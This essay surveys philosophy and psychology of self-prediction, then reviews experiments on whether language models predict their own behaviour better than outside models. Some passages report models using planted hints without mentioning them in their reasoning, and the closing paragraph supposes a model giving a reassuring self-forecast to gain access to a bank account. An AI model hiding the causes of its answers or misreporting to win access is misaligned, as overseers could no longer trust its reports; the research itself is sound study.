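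Credences in one's own options can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, a good predictor of people, is waiting in one of the two cities. Suppose the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo always equals his credence $p$ that he will go there. He then gives himself a chance of $1-p$ of surviving in Aleppo and $p$ of surviving in Damascus. If he is 70 per cent confident that he will flee, staying looks better, because it gives him a 0.7 chance of surviving and fleeing gives him 0.3. Once he thinks he is more likely to stay than flee, fleeing looks better. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent repeatedly raises its credence in whichever options look better than average. In this case, the man's credence that he will flee can settle at one half, where the two cities look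 equally good. Hájek also cites game theory, where some standard definitions of equilibrium assume that players have probabilities for their own actions, including their mistakes.

Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that a theory of decision is not meant to describe the process of deliberating. This defends his claim that decision models can do without credences about the agent's own choice, but it doesn't show that a person has no use for them.

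### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce goes further and makes a person's beliefs about her own decision part of how she decides. In his model, as Liu and Price explain it, the diner's confidence in "I decide on the red" rises and falls with how good the red seems, and she has decided once she is certain. Basing a belief about the weather on what she would like would be wishful thinking, but a belief about her own decision can be self-fulfilling. If being sure that she has decided on red is enough to make it true, she has evidence for the belief as soon as she holds it. Joyce infers that someone deliberating may legitimately ignore other evidence about what she is likely to do, such as having ordered white on her last ten visits.

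Ramsey, by contrast, thought that the diner forms an intention first and only then a belief about what she will do. Liu and Price argue that the disagreement is mostly about whether to call her growing inclination a belief. On both accounts, she can settle what she will do without first consulting her record.

In 1960 the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay considered forecasts made by somebody else. Fink summarises and criticises his argument in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. Suppose that the brain is deterministic, and that an observer scans the diner's brain and correctly calculates that she will order red if nobody interferes. If the observer tells her and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state that the observer scanned, and the calculation may no longer hold. MacKay concluded that, until she chooses, there is no forecast of her choice that she would be right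 to believe and wrong to reject. In his view, she is therefore not ignorant of a fact that the observer knows.

Fink objects that the observer could calculate the effects of telling her and adjust the forecast so that it stays true. This is the fixed point that a newspaper looks for when it publishes an election forecast. Whether the adjustment defeats MacKay depends on how the diner reacts:

| Diner | If she believes "red" | If she believes "white" | Forecasts she would be right to believe |
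|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | orders white | orders red | neither |
| Suggestible | orders red | orders white | either |
| Settled | orders red | orders red | "red" only |

No adjustment makes the forecast correct for the contrary diner. For the suggestible diner, the observer can announce "red" and be right if she believes it, but she would have been equally right to reject it and believe "white". MacKay's conclusion therefore still holds for her after the adjustment. It fails for the settled diner, who has loved this restaurant's red for years and will order it whatever she believes, so she would be mistaken to reject the forecast.

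MacKay's argument is stronger when the forecast describes the diner's entire brain state, because that state includes whether she believes the forecast. If the forecast describes her as believing it, then it is false unless she does, so even the settled diner is not bound to accept it. The argument therefore works for a complete description of a person but not for every forecast of what she will choose.

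Fink also asks whether someone who knows what she will choose can still deliberate. He suggests that she can, at moments when she is not thinking about what she knows, but admits that this is speculative and sounds a little schizophrenic.

### Looking at the options instead of oneself

Hájek finds it odd that onlookers are allowed credences about the diner's choice when she is not, since she has better evidence. She can feel a slight inclination towards the red that nobody else can detect. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* with the idea of *transparency*, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone asked whether she believes it is raining usually looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. Similarly, someone asked what she is going to do normally answers by considering what would be best to do, and her answer is a decision.

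Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner instead asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. The guest can only hear the second question as a repetition of the first, because while he is still choosing, he answers both by deciding.

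They also reply to the complaint that credences would have to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. Ordinary reasoning has similar gaps. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it, and is now thinking over new evidence. Reporting her credence as 75 per cent would be misleading, but she doesn't have a new one yet.

This defends the thesis for one sense of "credence", an estimate that a person bases on evidence about herself while she is deciding. Liu and Price accept that she may remember an earlier estimate, or have a credence that reflects a tentative decision. While the guest is deciding, his phone could accurately forecast his order from his past breakfasts. Liu and Price deny only that this forecast is his own answer to the question of what he will order, since the phone does not take responsibility for the order. Understood this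 way, the thesis restricts how the guest can answer that question himself while treating the answer as up to him, but it does not limit how well anyone can predict what he will order.

### Resolving to do something difficult

A person who decides to order toast can usually assume that she will, because ordering toast is easy. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks the real difficulty arises when someone resolves to do something people often fail at, such as giving up smoking. She seems to be ignoring the evidence if she believes she will succeed, but it is hard to see how her resolution can be sincere if she believes she will probably fail. She could avoid the problem by never making difficult resolutions, but her life would be poorer for it.

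*Agency and Evidence*, by Marušić and Schwenkler, describes a woman who wants to run a marathon that allocates places by lottery. She has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place and, judging by the evidence, an 80 per cent chance of going through with it if she does. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both and put her overall chance of running at 64 per cent. Her decision to run can be conditional on getting a place, but it makes no sense for it to be conditional on her actually running. An injured ankle on the day would give her a reason to stay at home, but merely wanting to stay in bed would not, so her decision should not make an exception for that.

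Marušić and Schwenkler accept that evidence about how hard it is to run a marathon matters when a runner decides whether the goal is worth the effort and how to pursue it. She may decide, for example, to join a training group or to spend the week before the race watching films about runners. But they think it is a mistake for her to treat her own giving up as a risk like losing the lottery, because she would then have to say that she will run, though there is a 20 per cent chance that she won't. They regard that statement as incoherent.

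They also hold that she can reasonably decide to run without *knowing* that she will. They compare her to someone who does a long calculation correctly but doesn't know the answer is right, because they often make mistakes in such calculations. Past failures likewise count against any claim to know the future, even when they don't count against the decision.

Vavova takes the middle position that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. The runner can estimate her own odds as a bookmaker would, but if she relies on that estimate when deciding, she treats something under her control as though it were not, and may bring about her own failure. On the other hand, a smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try at a stressful time and without support. Vavova tentatively suggests that if success is up to a person, her credence that she will fail could be lower than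 the known chance. This would make her prediction less accurate on average. If the chance of failure really is 30 per cent and she puts it at 20, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22. Vavova also suggests that statistics may be weaker evidence about matters that are up to the person, in which case the true chance may not be 30 per cent.

The disagreement matters most when a failed attempt is worse than none. Suppose the woman can join a relay team. Running with the team is worth 10 to her, letting it down is worth −50, and staying out is worth 0. If she counts her 20 per cent chance of giving up as a risk, joining is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and she should decline. If she treats running as up to her, she compares 10 with 0 and joins. Marušić and Schwenkler could still advise her to decline because the race is so hard, but they could not include the probability of her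 giving up in the calculation.

Levi's version of the thesis lets her use the forecast because, as Rabinowicz notes, it allows people to predict their own later choices just as they predict other people's. When she signs the entry form, the choice to get up and train on a cold March morning is still months away, and signing does not settle it. She can use the 80 per cent figure to decide whether to join and whether to ask a teammate to knock on her door. But when she is deciding that morning whether to get up, the figure gives her no reason to stay in bed.

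## Experiments on self-prediction in people and language models

A runner who gives herself an 80 per cent chance of completing her training may be relying on how often other people give up, on her own past attempts, or on a determination that only she can feel. Philosophers say she has *privileged access* to states like that determination. Her forecast may also come true because making it strengthened her resolve.

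Researchers can't tell from a correct forecast alone why it was correct, so they need a comparison. To test for privileged access, they compare the forecaster with an outsider who has the same evidence about past behaviour. If a delivery robot and a clerk with the robot's trip log predict its turns equally well, the robot's access to its own travel-time estimates has given it no advantage. To test whether making a forecast causes it to come true, researchers compare people who made a forecast with similar people who did not.

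### Forecasts that change behaviour

In three experiments published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request. He then compared how many of them agreed to the real request with how many agreed in a control group that had made no forecast. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the results:

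| Request | Control group: agreed | Forecasters: predicted they would agree | Forecasters: agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society | 4% | 48% | 31% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 67% | 29% | 33% |

The people who were asked to predict whether they would collect for charity overestimated their helpfulness by 44 percentage points, compared with the control group. But 31 per cent of them then agreed to help, so making the forecast seems to have raised the rate by 27 points and removed more than half of the error. In the other two experiments, the forecasts were 24 and 38 points lower than the control group's rates, but within 4 points of what the forecasters did. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". Unlike participants in the Berlin brain-signal contest,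 who had a reason to defy a prediction, Sherman's had a reason to fulfil theirs, since most people want to be charitable and to avoid being foolish.

These results are not evidence of privileged access. If the forecasters had accurately reported how they were disposed to act before Sherman asked them, only about 4 per cent would have said they would collect for charity. The experiments were also small. The charity experiment had 91 participants in two groups of about equal size, so the rates of 4 and 31 per cent correspond to about two and fourteen people.

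Later experiments had mixed results. Before the 1984 US presidential election, all the students asked for a forecast said they would vote, and 87 per cent did, compared with 62 per cent of a control group. In a study of 1,139 people in Seattle two years later, turnout was about 87 per cent with or without a forecast, perhaps because so many people were going to vote anyway. University alumni who forecast whether they would pledge money to a fund-raising campaign were no more likely to pledge than others. Spangenberg and Greenwald report that these alumni seem to have taken the question as an attempt to manipulate them, which Rummens and Cuypers give as one reason for defying a prediction.

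The effect has appeared mainly when one choice was socially desirable and people had too little experience to predict confidently what they would do. Someone who has turned down the same appeal every year is more like the diner who will order red wine whatever she believes she will order.

The newest large meta-analysis suggests that the effect is usually tiny. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants. Answering questions about a health-related behaviour changed it by 0.06 standard deviations on average. By a standard conversion, this would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 53, or the 4 per cent in Sherman's control group to 4.4. Some trials that found no effect also appear to have gone unpublished. In the six preregistered trials, which had about 59,000 participants, the estimate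 was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Most of these trials used questionnaires about attitudes, intentions or past behaviour, and directly asking people for a forecast may have a larger effect. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier analysis that found an effect of 0.29 for questions asking people to predict their behaviour, and 0.12 for questions about intentions alone. An effect of 0.29 would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 63 per cent. However, Wilding and colleagues' own analysis of 94 tests found an average of only 0.14, with smaller effects in the better-controlled studies. Sherman's results show that predicting one's own behaviour can help make the prediction come true, but a forecaster should not expect an effect nearly as large as his.

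### Forecasting one's own generosity

In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested how well people predict their own behaviour by asking students about themselves and their peers. Before a charity's annual daffodil sale, 83 per cent of students predicted that they would buy a flower, and on average they expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one, but only 43 per cent did (Dunning, 2013, *The paradox of knowing*).

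At least 40 per cent of the students must therefore have been wrong about themselves. A forecast that no student would buy a daffodil would have been wrong for 43 per cent of them, so the students' own forecasts were at best slightly more accurate. Making the forecast may have led some students to buy a flower, but there was still a 40-point gap between the share who predicted they would buy one and the share who did.

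In a laboratory game where each player could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84 per cent of participants predicted that they would cooperate, and they expected 64 per cent of others to do so. The actual rate was 61 per cent. Dunning explains that his team usually gives the real choice to a separate but equivalent group, so the forecasts cannot have brought the actual rate close to 64 per cent by influencing people's choices.

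These averages show that people know roughly how generous others are and overestimate their own generosity, but not who can better tell the generous individuals from the rest. A student may overestimate her chance of voting and still know better than anyone else whether she is keener to vote than her classmates. Dunning's team tested this in an election study by correlating forecasts with actual voting. The correlation was 0.51 for people's forecasts of their own behaviour and 0.48 for forecasts by peers who had only five pieces of information about the person.

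Dunning correctly concludes that peers predict about as well as people themselves, but the peers were given information about the people whose behaviour they were predicting. In a similar study, this information included how interested the person was in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won, which only that person could easily supply. The similar accuracy is therefore compatible with people having privileged access to their own interests and hopes. It suggests that once people have reported these, the rest of their self-knowledge adds little to the forecast.

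People also seem to use different evidence for themselves and for others. In another experiment, students predicted whether they would help a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They gave themselves about a 90 per cent chance of helping, whether alone or in a group of three, but expected the group to reduce other people's helping from 72 to 50 per cent. The actual rates were 50 per cent for people alone and 23 per cent for those in groups. The students understood that being in a group makes people less likely to help, but assumed that they were exempt.

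Dunning's explanation is that people predict others' behaviour from their circumstances and past behaviour, but predict their own from their intentions. This fits Liu and Price's account of a guest who answers a question about his breakfast by deciding what to have. Some of the students who said they would buy a daffodil may have been making a resolution rather than weighing evidence. Their answers were still poor as forecasts, and Dunning advises people who need to predict their own behaviour accurately to ask what others would do in the same situation.

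### What friends judge better

An outsider's advantage also depends on the trait they are judging. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people judge their own traits better than others do when the traits are hard to observe from outside, and that others judge better when the traits are highly desirable or undesirable. Vazire describes a test of this idea in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010). Participants and their friends rated the participants' traits, and the researchers compared both sets of ratings with the participants' behaviour in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, the researchers had each participant give a speech to a stern-looking experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their own body. Observers then watched the recording for nervous movements of the hands and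 mouth.

Participants rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while the friends rated the participants' intelligence and creativity more accurately. The two did not differ in accuracy for talkativeness and assertiveness. In the terms used earlier for forecasts, the friends were too optimistic about intelligence and creativity but discriminated better. They gave more flattering ratings than the participants gave themselves, but the participants they rated highest tended to score highest on the tests, whereas those who rated themselves highest did not.

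Later work supports the general idea more than the exact list of traits. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested 448 young people aged 14 or 18 and found that the participants and their peers could both judge the participants' creativity and numerical ability. Among the 14-year-olds, only peers gave valid estimates of verbal intelligence. *Believing in one's abilities* reports the same blind spot for verbal intelligence across several studies, and finds that people usually know more than others do about their own ability to understand themselves and deal with other people.

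Rating a trait is different from forecasting a particular action. In an earlier study, Vazire and Matthias Mehl compared ratings with everyday behaviour. Participants carried a recorder that switched on at intervals over four days. Their ratings and those of people close to them were about equally accurate overall, but participants knew better how much they argued, while those close to them knew better how often they went to class. An outsider can count trips to class without privileged access, and may also notice a pattern that the person misses, much as Aaronson's program detected patterns in key presses.

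### Giving a second model the same evidence

A person and their friends never have quite the same evidence about that person's behaviour, because only that person was present for all of it. Researchers can control this difference much better with language models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a second model to predict the first from the same behavioural data. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model predicts it, the first is probably using information that isn't in the data.

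Each model had to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, it might have to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". For other questions, it had to predict whether its next number in a sequence would be odd or even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions with correct answers, then tested it on kinds of task not included in this training.

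Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, though more capable, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time after training on the same data. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent accuracy. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't simply reflect one of them being a better predictor in general. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

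A self-trained model could also score well because training had made its behaviour more predictable, for instance by making it give the same few answers to every prompt. Binder and colleagues checked this by selecting prompts on which the answers were about as varied as before training, and the advantage remained. The forecasts could not directly influence the answers, because the model made its forecast in one conversation and answered the prompt in another.

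In a further experiment, the researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behaviour, but the training included no examples of predicting the new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old answers.

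The advantage did not extend to every task. Models could not beat always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer and then working out the property in question. That would explain the failures, because a language model runs once for each word or part of a word it writes, and each run depends on what it has written so far. It may be able to foresee a single word in one run, but a 200-word review normally takes at least 200 runs. Lloyd identified this difficulty for any system that tries to simulate itself faster than it acts.

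The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when the models predicted whether they would change an answer after a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. Both did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so both had learned something useful about when Llama changes its answer when challenged.

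None of the outsiders was a near-copy of the model it had to predict, even where the advantage was large. A near-copy might have done almost as well because it resembled the target, without access to the target's internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that a model can model itself better than other models can, because it has access to the abstractions it has learned. It adds that this does not require the model to be aware of its own processing. Similarly, a person can predict which word they would use for a piece of furniture by thinking of the furniture, without observing their own mind.

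### Self-knowledge that outsiders can share

A model can describe itself correctly without using privileged access. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that tendency when asked. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) gives the example of models trained to make risky decisions. Anyone who read the training examples could also see that the examples favour risk, so an outsider with the same evidence might give the same description. The model's description could still be useful to someone who doesn't know how it was trained.

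Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options according to randomly selected weights, which made the answer harder to guess. A model choosing flats, for example, might have to give ceiling height a lot of weight and rent very little. The models could then report their weights with some accuracy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that they made their choices and their reports in separate conversations, so they could not work out the weights by rereading their choices. Untrained models that tried to guess the weights did no better than chance, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense as an explanation. But the untrained models had not seen the training choices, and an outsider who had seen them could estimate the weights with ordinary statistics. Training might also have stored the weights as facts about the model, which it could recall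 without examining how it makes a decision.

In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A model that answers such questions correctly may therefore be using general knowledge of grammar rather than reading its own probabilities.

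Their other result concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains why this does not demonstrate privileged access. A model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, and another model that sees the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

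Temperature is a hard test because the software applies it after the network has calculated its probabilities, and the network does not receive the setting as an input. The model could still have had an advantage if it had detected words in the sentence to which it had assigned low probability. There was no sign that it did, but a model might fail this test and still have better access to states inside the network.

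### Forecasting success

A model that predicts whether it will answer a question correctly has to predict both its answer and whether that answer is true. An outsider may be able to predict the model's success by recognising difficult questions. The model might also use internal information, such as whether its possible answers are concentrated on one name or spread over twenty.

Binder and colleagues describe two ways to test whether a model predicts its own success from knowledge of itself or from superficial features of the questions. The first is to train the model to predict its success on one set of questions, then test it on a very different set. If it stays well calibrated, it is probably not relying on superficial features. The second is to train another model to predict the first one's success, as in the main experiment. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with models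 at about the level of GPT-3. Their results were mixed but generally favoured self-prediction.

The newer agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested rated their confidence only after finishing a task. An outsider who read the finished work could also have rated it, so even highly accurate ratings would not have been evidence of privileged access. An agent that makes its forecast before a task, and may decline the task, can make a forecast of failure true by not trying. To test the accuracy of such forecasts, researchers therefore need to make the agent attempt the tasks it expects to fail.

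### Whether a model's explanations help others predict it

If a model understands why it behaves as it does, its explanation should help people predict what it would do in slightly different circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one test, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses when the code used the names "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed them "a" and "b". An explanation that identified the names as the cause would have allowed an outsider to predict the drop in errors.

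Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models predicted well, even on new kinds of prompt, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable outside model that read the same transcripts without training on the target's behaviour. The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself, so there was no sign of privileged access.

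This result may differ from Binder and colleagues' main result because the kind of question was different. The second letter of an answer depends on quirks of the particular model, whereas names like "max" and "min" could mislead many models, so an outsider can foresee the mistake from general knowledge. The researchers also filtered out behaviour that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording, and inside information might help most in those cases. Results may also differ for larger models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Belinda Li and colleagues in which models needed much less training data to explain themselves than to explain other models, which suggests that inside information gives some advantage.

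Training models to write full explanations helped weak outside models predict the target's behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. Explanations can also leave out the real cause. In experiments described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers planted hints in a prompt, and the models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

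Looking inside the model did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting the target's internal activity, and none improved its forecasts over reading the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other. An engineer who inspects the delivery robot knows that the two travel-time estimates determine its route, whereas an observer can read every number in a language model and still not know which ones determine its behaviour.

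In all these experiments, the researchers could check a forecast by running the model on the edited prompt, which is also the most reliable way to predict its behaviour. A self-forecast would be more valuable where that test is unsafe, such as when predicting whether a model would misuse access to a real bank account. But observers would then have to rely on the forecast without checking it first, and a model seeking the access would have a reason to give a reassuring answer.
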